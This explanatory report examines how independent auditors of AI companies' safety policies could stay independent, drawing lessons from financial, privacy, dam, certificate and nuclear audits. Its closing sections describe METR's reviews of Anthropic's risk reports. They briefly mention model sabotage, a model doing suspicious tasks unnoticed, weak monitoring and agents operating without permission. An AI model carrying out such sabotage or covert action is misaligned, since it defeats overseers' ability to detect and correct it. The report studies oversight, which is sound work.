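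This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because nobody assigned the payers at random. The researchers compared audits of the same factory and adjusted for many other differences, but they may have missed some. They also counted the violations that auditors recorded, and had no engineers to check how many there really were. The smaller effect is still plausible, because the customers nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid had less control over its audit than a plant in Gujarat did.

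Better-trained teams also recorded more violations, about 0.14 more for each extra course that the team's best-trained member had taken. Having a member with a graduate degree made no significant difference. All-female teams recorded 6% more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams recorded 7% more.

### What carries over to AI companies

Larkfield's examiner would have the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors, because an unfavourable report could cost it the next contract. The effect may not be as large, though, because many of the Gujarat auditors charged too little to cover the cost of taking all their readings, while a large accounting firm has a valuable reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can work better in a market with a few large auditors, but they say recent American history shows that it isn't reliable without oversight.

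Repeat checks would only partly carry over. A second examiner could pull the files on Larkfield's sixty dangerous findings and compare the sign-off dates again. But nobody can measure whether a finding has leaked the way an engineer can measure smoke from a chimney, and two honest biologists might disagree about whether the finding was dangerous.

The fall in pollution is the result least certain to carry over to AI companies, because it depended on a regulator that punished the worst plants. The White House accord sets no clear penalty for a company that ignores its auditor, so an independent examiner might give Brandt a more honest report on Larkfield without making Larkfield any safer.

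### Seven ways to depend on a client

An examiner's fee shouldn't depend on its findings, but Brundage and colleagues warn that this isn't enough if the examiner hopes for repeat business. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees counts as a threat to the firm's independence. An auditor that worked only for the accord's six signatories and charged them equally would get about 17% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, which would be easier to meet but would let auditors depend more on each client.

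Consulting creates a different problem. An examiner that had helped Larkfield design its two-reviewer rule would be judging its own work. AIUC comes close to this when it tests safeguards that it has helped a company fix.

An evaluator that takes no fee can still depend on the company for access. Philanthropists fund much of the outside testing of AI models, but an evaluator can't test the next model in depth unless the company cooperates. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke METR's authority at its discretion.

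The company may also control what the evaluator publishes. If Larkfield had a veto, Brandt might see reports only in the years when they were favourable. A right to redact is narrower, but it can have some of the same effect. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has offered outside evaluators the right to publish their findings, while keeping the right to remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive details. He ruled out removing a finding because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, still expected redactions to be "a political and commercial question", according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

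Friendships and job prospects are harder to regulate. Amodei wants evaluators to work alongside employees, which Edwards called "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An examiner might also hesitate to criticise Larkfield if they hoped to work there.

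Evaluators can also share funders with one another and with the industry. Bak-Coleman (2026) traces such ties among the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group that sets standards for outside testing, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. He argues that many of them grew with funding from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much AI safety research. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that others have attacked evaluators over the same connection.

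A shared funder is weaker grounds for suspicion than a fee from Larkfield, because a foundation that fears AI might welcome harsh findings. The suspicion is stronger if the donor owns shares in the company under review. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the forum's independence standard, AEF-1, doesn't require donors to disclose such stakes. He also says that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard can't stop a company from using future access as leverage. AEF-1 does require evaluators to disclose some conflicts, including financial dependence.

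### An accord that defines neither assessor nor independence

The White House accord is much vaguer than AEF-1. Desai, Schellman's chief executive, objects that it doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial ties before work begins, published methods and independent checks on their quality.

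Schellman sells such assessments, and stricter qualifications could keep out its cheaper competitors. None of these four proposals would stop an AI company from choosing and paying its own assessor. Her criticism of the accord is still right.

The accord lets signatories choose their own assessors. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, and presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the four credible but says the agreements fall short of an earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Another signatory could choose a far weaker assessor and present that agreement in the same way.

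### Who else could pay?

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having the company pay the auditor. They don't recommend any of them yet, because there is little evidence on how well they work, but they wanted to see progress by the end of 2026.

| Who pays | Why reports might improve | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk | It may ignore harms that its policies don't cover |
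| A fund run by a regulator | The company can't withhold the fee | Politicians may put pressure on the regulator |
| Business customers | They want to know whether the product is safe | They may care more about their own data than about dangerous research |
| A levy on all AI companies | Each company pays whatever the auditor finds | The companies may control the body that spends the money |

The largest companies can probably afford an audit. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an audit at their first assurance level would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and one at the second level $1 million or more. A company with $500 million in revenue would spend about 0.2% of it on a $1 million audit. Smaller developers would find it much harder to pay, and Desai warns against a process they can't afford. The Gujarat researchers tentatively estimated the reform's costs at $1,300 per plant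 and its benefits at $7,300.

Pooling the fees wouldn't achieve much if Larkfield could still choose the examiner, so someone else would have to do that. A government agency could, but it might favour or punish particular companies. Officials at the US government's centre for AI standards, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Drawing auditors by lottery from an approved list would leave officials less discretion, although whoever drew up the list would still have some power.

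Random assignment also creates a security risk, because Larkfield would have to show its dangerous findings to people it hadn't chosen. Larkfield could have a limited right to reject an examiner on security grounds, with an outsider deciding whether the grounds were genuine.

New examiners also need time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in complex settings, but Short and colleagues found that returning auditors recorded fewer violations. Larkfield could keep the same firm for three years while the firm rotated its staff, but each new examiner would be another person who had read the annex on dangerous research.

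### Cooling-off periods and auditors of auditors

A cooling-off period makes people wait before moving between a company and its auditor. It makes auditors less likely to go easy on a company in the hope of a job offer, and it keeps recent employees from judging their friends, but it also excludes some of the people who know the company's systems best. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues propose letting recent employees do narrow technical work under an independent lead auditor. The lead auditor would hold no direct stake in the company, and everyone else on the team would disclose theirs. Former employees of private AI companies may still have a stake to disclose, because they may be unable to sell their shares quickly.

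Brundage and colleagues also want a body modelled on the PCAOB to oversee the auditors. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. It could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, much as the engineers repeated readings in Gujarat. Creating such a body would probably take a new law, and AI companies or auditors might come to dominate it. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues would reserve many of the seats on the body's board for people from outside both industries and give several governments a say in appointments.

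### Are there enough auditors?

The main practical objection to these remedies is that few people outside the companies have the necessary expertise. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on the most capable AI. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* that AI companies often lure qualified people away with lucrative offers. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team.

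Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI researcher who led the work on assurance levels, answers that no single person needs every skill, and proposes mixed teams from accounting firms, cybersecurity companies, AI safety nonprofits and universities. His paper recommends extra training for academics, many of whom already have the technical skills. Several of his co-authors work for organisations that test or certify AI systems, and those organisations could benefit from more auditing.

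The shortage of auditors is a strong argument against long cooling-off periods, which shrink the pool. Pooled fees and outside assignment don't disqualify anyone, so the shortage is only a weak argument against them. Better pay may also attract more people. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered for the reformed scheme than the researchers needed.

The shortage also matters less for Larkfield's three policies than for tests of its models. An ordinary auditor can check whether the security team reviewed the access list each quarter, or whether the compliance officer answered within ten working days. Judging which findings are dangerous requires a biologist, but the biologist need not have worked at an AI company.

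Larkfield could make its examiner less dependent on it without waiting for a new law or for the profession to grow. It could invite Brandt's agency and other customers to choose the examiner. Larkfield would then sign a three-year contract at a fixed fee and give up any right to cancel it or block publication because of an unfavourable finding. The examiner might still hope for a second contract, but it would need to please the customers to get one.

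## How have attestations held up in other fields?

Outside examiners have vouched for a social network's privacy controls, a dam at a mine, and a company that issued security certificates to websites. Each failed badly while a favourable report was current. These cases show how an examiner can miss a serious problem, but they can't show how often attestations go wrong, because only the failures make the news. Inspections of audit firms give a rough idea of the frequency, and the American nuclear industry shows what a confidential review can achieve.

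### Conclusions written before the evidence

Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and other security credentials. An outside audit firm signs each report. In March 2026 a group of anonymous former customers accused Delve of inventing evidence and writing the auditors' conclusions itself (DeepDelver, *Delve*, 2026).

The accusation rests largely on a spreadsheet that Delve had accidentally left open to the public, with links to hundreds of draft reports. DeepDelver searched the text of the 494 SOC 2 reports among the files and found the same sentence about scanning devices in 493 of them. All 259 Type 2 reports contained the same tests with the same results. In every one, the auditor couldn't test certain controls because the client had supposedly had no security incidents, no significant changes of key staff and no departing customers.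 The sentence about incidents was missing the same verb in all 259 reports.

Some drafts contained the auditor's opinion before the client had described its own system. DeepDelver also says Delve supplied ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place and marked employees as trained when they had done no training.

Delve's chief executive told customers that the accusations were false and that their reports were still valid. The company says it doesn't issue reports, independent auditors are responsible for the opinions, and the allegedly pre-filled evidence was standard templates, according to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). In April the founders called the accusations a "coordinated smear campaign" based partly on fabricated claims and selective screenshots (The Tech, 2026).

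DeepDelver posted the files, so anyone can repeat the text search. The shared descriptions of controls prove little, because small companies that buy the same software may well adopt the same template. Identical test results for 259 companies are much harder to explain innocently, as are auditors' opinions on systems that nobody had described yet. But the files were drafts, and an auditor could in principle have done real tests later and rewritten the results. The auditors' working papers would probably show whether that happened, but the public can't see them.

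The dispute reached court after a data theft. In March 2026 hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used program for connecting to AI models, whose maker had obtained its security credentials through Delve. Mercor, which supplies training data to AI companies, was among the companies affected. Fortune (2026) reported that a hacking group claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. A proposed class action in a Texas federal court names Delve as a defendant alongside Mercor and LiteLLM's maker, and repeats the allegation of 494 fabricated reports.

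The allegations in the lawsuit were unproven as of April (ComplianceHub, 2026). There is still no known ruling on the claims against Delve, and no known professional discipline of the auditors who signed the reports. The plaintiffs also have to connect the reports to the theft. Mercor was not a Delve customer, and the hackers got in by stealing the credentials used to publish LiteLLM. A genuine SOC 2 examination might not have prevented that credential theft.

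Some of Delve's business partners acted before any ruling. The start-up investor Y Combinator dropped the company, although one founder described this as "parting ways". In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, announced that LiteLLM would seek new credentials through a competitor and find independent auditors. According to TechInformed, Delve offered its customers free repeat audits and penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into a system.

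If the allegations are true, confidentiality helped to hide the fraud. SOC 2 reports usually go only to a company's own customers, so each reader saw one report and had nothing to compare it with. Shortly before DeepDelver's post, a director at Schellman had told the Journal of Accountancy that some providers' reports were so alike that in any five of them only the logo would differ. Schellman competes with cheap providers and so has a reason to criticize them, but comparing reports is a good test. Brandt couldn't do this with a single report on Larkfield, but an oversight body that received every examiner's reports on AI companies could.

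### Tests that missed the breach

In 2011 Facebook settled charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, that it had deceived users about their privacy. The settlement required it to run a comprehensive privacy programme and have an independent professional assess the programme every two years for twenty years. Facebook hired PwC, a reputable firm. For the two years to February 2017, PwC concluded that the privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness" to provide reasonable assurance that they protected users' information.

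By then, the data of up to 87 million people had reached Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. A university researcher had collected it in 2014 through a personality quiz on Facebook. Only about 270,000 people installed the quiz, but it also gathered data on their friends. Facebook learned of the transfer from a newspaper in December 2015, ten months into the period PwC was assessing, and demanded that the data be deleted. Most of the public heard about it in March 2018.

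The quiz took the data with Facebook's permission, because Facebook let apps collect data about users' friends until 2015. Facebook's rules forbade developers from passing such data on, but the company did little to check whether they complied. PwC tested the controls that Facebook had described and relied partly on what managers told it. If a control required every developer to accept the rules before launching an app, an examiner could check a thousand apps, find no exceptions and still not know where any of the data went.

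PwC had noticed part of the problem years earlier. The New York Times reported in November 2018 that PwC's first assessment, in 2013, had found only limited evidence that Facebook checked whether some makers of phones and other devices followed its rules on users' data. PwC nevertheless judged the programme effective overall. The FTC had the full assessment, but this finding was blacked out in the public version. The finding became public after Senator Ron Wyden read the full text.

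This weakens the case for publishing a clean opinion and giving the details only to a regulator. Brandt would have less reason to rely on such an arrangement at Larkfield unless she knew someone at the regulator read the details and followed up on them.

In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty, and the FTC rewrote the rules for assessing the company. The assessor must now gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, and may not rely primarily on management's assertions. The FTC must also approve the assessor and can remove it. These changes address much of what went wrong, but only if the assessor also tests what happens to data after it leaves the company.

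### A seal that attracted the wrong sites

A certificate can mislead people if untrustworthy companies are the keenest to get one. TRUSTe sold privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. In a study first released in 2006, the economist Benjamin Edelman checked certified sites against ratings from SiteAdvisor, an automated service that downloaded sites' programs to look for spyware and gave the sites email addresses to see whether spam followed. About 5.4% of the certified sites were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of the others.

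The seal should therefore have made a visitor who knew nothing else about a site trust it slightly less. Edelman's explanation was adverse selection. A well-known, honest shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, while a dubious site gains a lot and will apply if the rules are lax enough for it to pass. TRUSTe also earned fees from the sites it certified, so it had little reason to turn applicants away.

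The comparison isn't entirely fair to TRUSTe, because SiteAdvisor measured spam and spyware while the seal was mainly about privacy policies. A site could warn in its policy that it would share visitors' addresses and then share them. But few visitors would have understood the seal so narrowly. Edelman also found that sites certified by a stricter rival, BBBOnline, were slightly more trustworthy than average, which suggests that the problem was lax rules, not seals in general.

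TRUSTe told the public that it rechecked every certified company each year, but the FTC alleged in 2014 that it had skipped the recheck more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000 and agreed not to misrepresent its certification process. Visitors couldn't tell which sites TRUSTe had failed to recheck, because those sites displayed the same seal as the others.

Adverse selection is a risk wherever AI companies can choose whether to be examined and by whom. If Larkfield had a worse reputation than its rivals, it would have more to gain from a favourable report and more reason to look for easy criteria. The six signatories of the White House accord have all promised to hire an auditor, so the promise can't help outsiders tell careful signatories from careless ones. Demanding public criteria could help them do so, as long as some companies fail them and outsiders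 can find out which.

### Signing under pressure

On 25 January 2019 a dam holding back mining waste collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil. The waste buried the mine's offices and canteen and killed 270 people. The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, had declared the dam stable in June and September 2018. The mine's owner, Vale, needed the declarations to keep the dam in operation.

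TÜV SÜD's engineers had measured the danger fairly well. They calculated the dam's safety factor against liquefaction, in which wet, sandy waste suddenly loses its strength and flows like a liquid. The safety factor is the dam's strength divided by the load on it, so a factor of 1 means that the dam is on the point of failing. The engineers calculated a factor of 1.09, but experts consulted by Vale had recommended at least 1.3.

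In emails that investigators later obtained, a TÜV SÜD engineer warned in May 2018 that the dam would probably not pass, and predicted that Vale would press the firm to sign anyway. The firm signed, accepting a lower safety factor than the experts had recommended. In January 2020, prosecutors in the state of Minas Gerais charged sixteen people from the two companies with homicide. The prosecutors alleged that Vale had rewarded cooperative consultants with contracts and dropped those who refused to sign. TÜV SÜD has denied legal responsibility for the collapse.

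The Gujarat experiment found similar pressure on auditors whom plants chose and paid. In Brumadinho, though, the examiner already knew that the dam's safety factor was 1.09, below the recommended 1.3, so better evidence wouldn't have helped. That figure stayed in a technical report while the authorities relied on a declaration that the dam was stable. If the declaration had included both numbers, a town official with no engineering training could have asked why they differed.

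Larkfield's examiner could give Brandt the equivalent by publishing each result next to the threshold in the criteria. The examiner might still decide that five missed sign-offs out of sixty were immaterial, but Brandt could disagree.

Brazil responded mainly by banning dams of this design, in which the owner raises the wall in stages on top of the waste, and ordering companies to dismantle the existing ones. In 2020, an international group convened by the mining industry, investors and the United Nations issued a global standard for such dams, with independent reviews and more public disclosure. The ban probably did more for safety than any rule on auditors could, because dismantling a dam removes the need to certify it.

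### A certified security company with one password

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued the digital certificates that web browsers use to recognise genuine websites. Anyone who could make DigiNotar issue a false certificate could impersonate Google or a bank. PwC had audited the company against a European standard for certificate issuers, and the Dutch telecoms regulator relied heavily on that audit.

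In the summer of 2011 an intruder took control of DigiNotar's systems and issued at least 531 false certificates. Someone used one of them to intercept traffic to Google from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. The security firm Fox-IT investigated and found that the servers it examined had no antivirus software and that the public web servers ran outdated programs. The servers that issued certificates all belonged to one network domain, so an intruder could reach them all with a single username and password, and the password was weak.

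An auditor can miss all this if they examine how a company manages security but don't try to break in. DigiNotar had procedures, assigned responsibilities and physically protected rooms for its most sensitive equipment. These controls may have worked as described, but they didn't stop an intruder who came in over the network. At Larkfield, the examiner might likewise find that the security team had rechecked the access list every quarter, but never learn that someone who wasn't on the list could copy the model weights. A penetration test would be a better check for that kind of weakness.

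DigiNotar also didn't warn the public when it discovered the intrusion in July, though it brought in a security firm and revoked the false certificates it knew about. A Gmail user in Iran exposed the problem in late August after Google's browser displayed a warning. Within days, browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates and the Dutch government took over its operations. The company went bankrupt in September.

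The industry then tightened its security rules for certificate issuers, and Google developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that list the certificates issuers create. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. Google's Chrome browser has required new certificates to be logged since 2018. The logs reduced the need to trust audits, because outsiders could look for false certificates themselves. Larkfield can't publish a log of its dangerous findings in the same way.

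### How often do audits fall short?

The best statistics on the quality of auditors' work come from financial audits in the United States. Every year, PCAOB inspectors review a selection of audits to check whether the firm had enough evidence for its opinion when it signed. In 2025, they found that the Big Four, the largest accounting firms, had too little evidence in 8% of the audits inspected. Flook (2026) reports rates of 5% each for Deloitte and Ernst & Young, 9% for PwC and 13% for KPMG.

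Other firms did much worse. BDO and Grant Thornton, the next two, had rates of 34% and 33%. The PCAOB reported a rate of 39% across all firms inspected in 2024, down from 46% in 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage-firm audits they selected in 2025.

None of these figures is the failure rate of a typical audit, because the inspected audits are not a random sample. The PCAOB picks many of them because something about the company or the auditor looks risky, and its inspectors concentrate on the difficult parts of the accounts. This probably makes the rates higher than they would be for randomly chosen audits. But inspectors don't review every part of a file, so they will miss some faults.

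A deficient audit also doesn't necessarily mean that the company's financial statements were materially misstated, as the PCAOB (2026) cautions in its report on Deloitte, where it found serious deficiencies in three of 64 audits. The auditor might have reached the right answer without doing enough work to know it was right. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents auditors, adds in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that the inspections are not meant as a comprehensive assessment of a firm, and the PCAOB agrees.

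The latest improvement may not be entirely real. The Big Four's deficiency rate was 12% in 2020 and 16% in 2021, according to Thomson Reuters. It was 26% in both 2022 and 2023 and 20% in 2024, then suddenly dropped to 8%. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37% to 5% in two years. George Kramer, who worked in the PCAOB's legal office for twelve years, calculates in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) that the latest fall across the four firms would happen by chance about once in 14,000 times. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been 14% to 17%.

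Kramer suspects that the regulator has become more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, has replaced all but one of its board members and cut its budget. Audit firms can challenge a draft finding before it is published, and Kramer thinks the new board may have removed some. He concedes that this is speculation about a confidential process. Inspectors may also have picked easier audits in 2025, which his calculation can't rule out. The rate was 12% as recently as 2020, so 8% is perhaps less surprising than he suggests. An outsider can't tell whether the low rate reflects better audits or more lenient inspections, much as Brandt can't tell whether a good result reflects a safe company or a lenient examiner.

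Financial auditors have detailed standards, long experience and a regulator that inspects their files. Even so, in recent years inspectors have found too little evidence behind roughly one in twelve to one in four of the Big Four audits they selected. Examiners of AI companies' safety policies will start with less experience and vaguer criteria, and nobody yet inspects their work in this way. Their first reports will probably be no more reliable than financial audits.

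### The nuclear industry's private ratings

Confidential review has probably worked best at American nuclear power plants. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the companies that ran the country's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and check one another's plants.

About every two years, a team from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) spends roughly two weeks at each nuclear plant. Many of its members are on loan from other plants, so they know what good work looks like and which shortcuts are tempting. They watch operators and maintenance crews, interview staff and review records. INPO then discusses its findings with the company's leaders and rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It doesn't publish the report or the rating.

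*Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book by the political scientist Joseph Rees, explains why companies take the ratings seriously. Three Mile Island had taught them that an accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. Each chief executive therefore had a selfish interest in how well the others ran their reactors. INPO used this interest at an annual meeting, where the executives learned how the plants compared, and the leaders of the worst plants had to face colleagues whose businesses they were endangering.

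A poor rating also costs money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the power companies, requires members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's evaluations when setting premiums. The companies would share the cost of a major accident through the insurer, which gives them another reason to want honest ratings.

INPO argues that secrecy makes its reviews more candid. An operator may admit a mistake to an engineer from another plant but not to someone whose notes could end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, can see INPO's evaluations but doesn't normally release them. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold INPO reports from a public-interest group, partly because the industry had supplied them voluntarily.

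Performance improved greatly in the following decades. American reactors had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns each in 1980, and the typical reactor had fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the NRC also tightened its rules and owners had a financial reason to keep their reactors running. Plants weren't randomly assigned to INPO, so its effect is hard to separate from these other causes.

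Peer pressure didn't work on every company. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing assessment of its management, and the top executives soon left. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended on there being a regulator that could close a plant.

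The clearest failure was at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers found a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Acid leaking from the cooling system had eaten through some six inches of steel, leaving only a lining about three-eighths of an inch thick to hold in the high-pressure water. The corrosion had gone on for years while teams from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) visited the plant and Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspectors were permanently based there.

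Earlier signs included rust that kept clogging filters inside the building and photographs from 2000 that showed reddish deposits running down from the lid. Staff had repeatedly restarted the reactor without cleaning all the acid off, and came to treat the deposits as routine. The plant's good reputation also made outsiders less suspicious. In 2006 its operator admitted that employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC about the inspections. Even experienced reviewers with access to the whole plant may miss what staff no longer consider a problem or have decided to hide.

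In response, INPO warned every plant about this kind of corrosion and paid more attention to safety culture, meaning whether staff put safety ahead of production and feel able to raise concerns. A reviewer at Larkfield could assess safety culture by asking researchers in private when they last delayed a project because of a dangerous finding, and what their manager said.

AI companies share some of the conditions that helped INPO. The companies are few, and a disaster caused by one could bring harsh rules for all. But most power companies had local monopolies when they founded INPO, so they could tell each other about their mistakes without losing customers. Larkfield competes directly with the companies whose experts would be best qualified to review it, and would have good reason not to show them its research. AI companies also have no mutual insurer of this kind, and no American regulator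 licenses their laboratories as the NRC licenses reactors.

Even a perfect copy of INPO wouldn't give Brandt a report to read. People living near Davis-Besse couldn't look up its rating, and their safety depended on whether the company, its peers or the NRC acted on what they knew. A similar body for AI could make Larkfield safer, but Brandt would need some public evidence that the body was willing to fail a company and that a company it failed would have to change.

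## What have reviewers inside AI companies been able to tell the public?

AI companies have no equivalent of INPO, but METR has reviewed confidential material at several of them since 2025 and published its conclusions. These reviews are the closest practice to the attestation Brandt needs. METR has publicly criticised companies' evidence and disclosed what a company blocked. In its deepest review, however, it couldn't publish most of the important evidence. The reviews concern how dangerous a company's models are, not whether staff follow an internal policy.

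METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, though the companies give it free access to their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and promises to disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove. METR therefore avoids the problem that fees created for the Gujarat auditors, but it still depends on the companies for access.

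### The first review, October 2025

In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assesses the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models. Sabotage here means harmful acts that a model commits on its own initiative and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report concludes that the risk was very low and describes the exercise as practice for duties that Anthropic's safety framework might later impose. Anthropic released it with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

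METR read the report with and without Anthropic's redactions. It also received a draft of the staff review, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to conclude that Opus 4 fell below a more dangerous level of autonomy. It asked key employees follow-up questions. Near the start, it asked Anthropic to fill in an "assurance checklist" of assumptions on which METR expected its assessment to rest. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) includes the checklist, but METR couldn't publish the answers.

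METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main reservation was that the tests might have missed some harmful reasoning by the model, though METR thought this unlikely.

The review also improved the report. METR listed 23 issues in an earlier version, six of them significant, and 12 in the final version, three of them significant. Anthropic revised the text or answered questions to address many of the issues that were dropped. But the public saw only the final version and, apart from METR's count, had little way to tell how much weaker the draft had been.

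METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or anything it depended on, which is close to the subject of Larkfield's third policy. An examiner of a noncompliance policy would have to go much further and check the case files to see whether the compliance officer had answered on time. Even those files would not show problems that employees were too frightened to report.

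METR said at the time that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. The lower assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose have the same weakness.

### Reading the blacked-out passages

In the pilot, Anthropic asked METR to read the passages that the company had blacked out and comment on them in public. METR judged the redactions by four criteria:

- **Scope:** what kind of material the company removed, and how much of it.
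- **Justification:** whether METR agreed with the reasons the company gave in public.
- **Balance:** whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and the public's interest in knowing.
- **Materiality:** whether any hidden passage mattered to METR's disagreements with the company.

In March 2026, METR used the same criteria for Anthropic's sabotage report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had made five redactions, attributing four to intellectual property and one to public safety. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), one of the four contained no intellectual property but was commercially sensitive, and "public safety and operational security" would have been a better label for the fifth redaction. METR thought that publishing the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic without significantly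 improving the public's understanding of the risk, though the company could have released part of one passage with little downside.

These corrections are small, but METR could make them only because it had compared each label with the redacted text. If Larkfield cut an embarrassing exception from its report and labelled the redaction "public safety", a reviewer with METR's access and right to comment could tell Brandt that the label was wrong.

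The criteria cover what a company removes from a document, but not what it never put in. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions about the Opus 4.6 report, and METR didn't judge whether the answers belonged in the public version. In one answer, Anthropic said that an experiment on the model's ability to carry out suspicious tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

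METR published an outline of that exchange. It also marked each objection it had dropped or softened because of a private answer, so readers could see where its confidence depended on information they couldn't check.

In May 2026 METR reviewed another Anthropic report, on the risk from AI that automates research and development. This time there were no redactions for METR to comment on. But the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey that Anthropic only summarised, and METR (2026) didn't assess whether Anthropic should have left the details out. A report can therefore have no redactions and still keep its main evidence private. Larkfield's two-page summary of its infohazard policy would have no redactions either, because Larkfield would leave out what it wanted to hide.

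### A sound conclusion on weak evidence

METR often agreed with Anthropic's conclusions while criticizing the arguments for them. In March it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from harmful actions by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. It objected that Anthropic had relied mainly on a small survey of employees to show what the model could not do.

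METR's criticism in May was sharper. METR (2026) wrote that if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. It accepted that conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no".

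The PCAOB similarly warns that a deficient audit doesn't necessarily mean the accounts were wrong. It would help Brandt if a report on Larkfield made the same kind of distinction, which a one-sentence opinion is too short to do. For example, an examiner might believe that no dangerous finding had leaked, because none had turned up outside the company, but still report that the register was too incomplete to confirm this.

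For the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) published separate reviews of the February and March versions, with an appendix on how the two reviews differed. It did the same in May and advised readers to start with its review of the original report. This fixes the pilot's drawback, because outsiders can see which faults the company corrected after the reviewer found them.

### Control over the published text

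Companies' rights over METR's text varied widely during 2026. The broadest review, published in May, assessed the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating without permission. It covered 16 February to 16 March and examined what harm the agents could do, why they might try, and whether they would have the opportunity. METR wrote a private report for each company and one public report. The companies decided which confidential evidence METR could disclose but "had no editorial control", according to METR's posts in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. According to the redaction statement in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

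METR had weaker terms in September for a short summary of its tests on a new model, Claude Mythos 5.1. METR (2026) disclosed in a note on independence at the top of the summary that Anthropic could review and edit the draft. Edits are harder for readers to detect than redactions, which can leave a visible gap.

In October METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's August risk report on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think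 its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but allowed its publication.

| Review in 2026 | What METR worked from | What the company could do to METR's text | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
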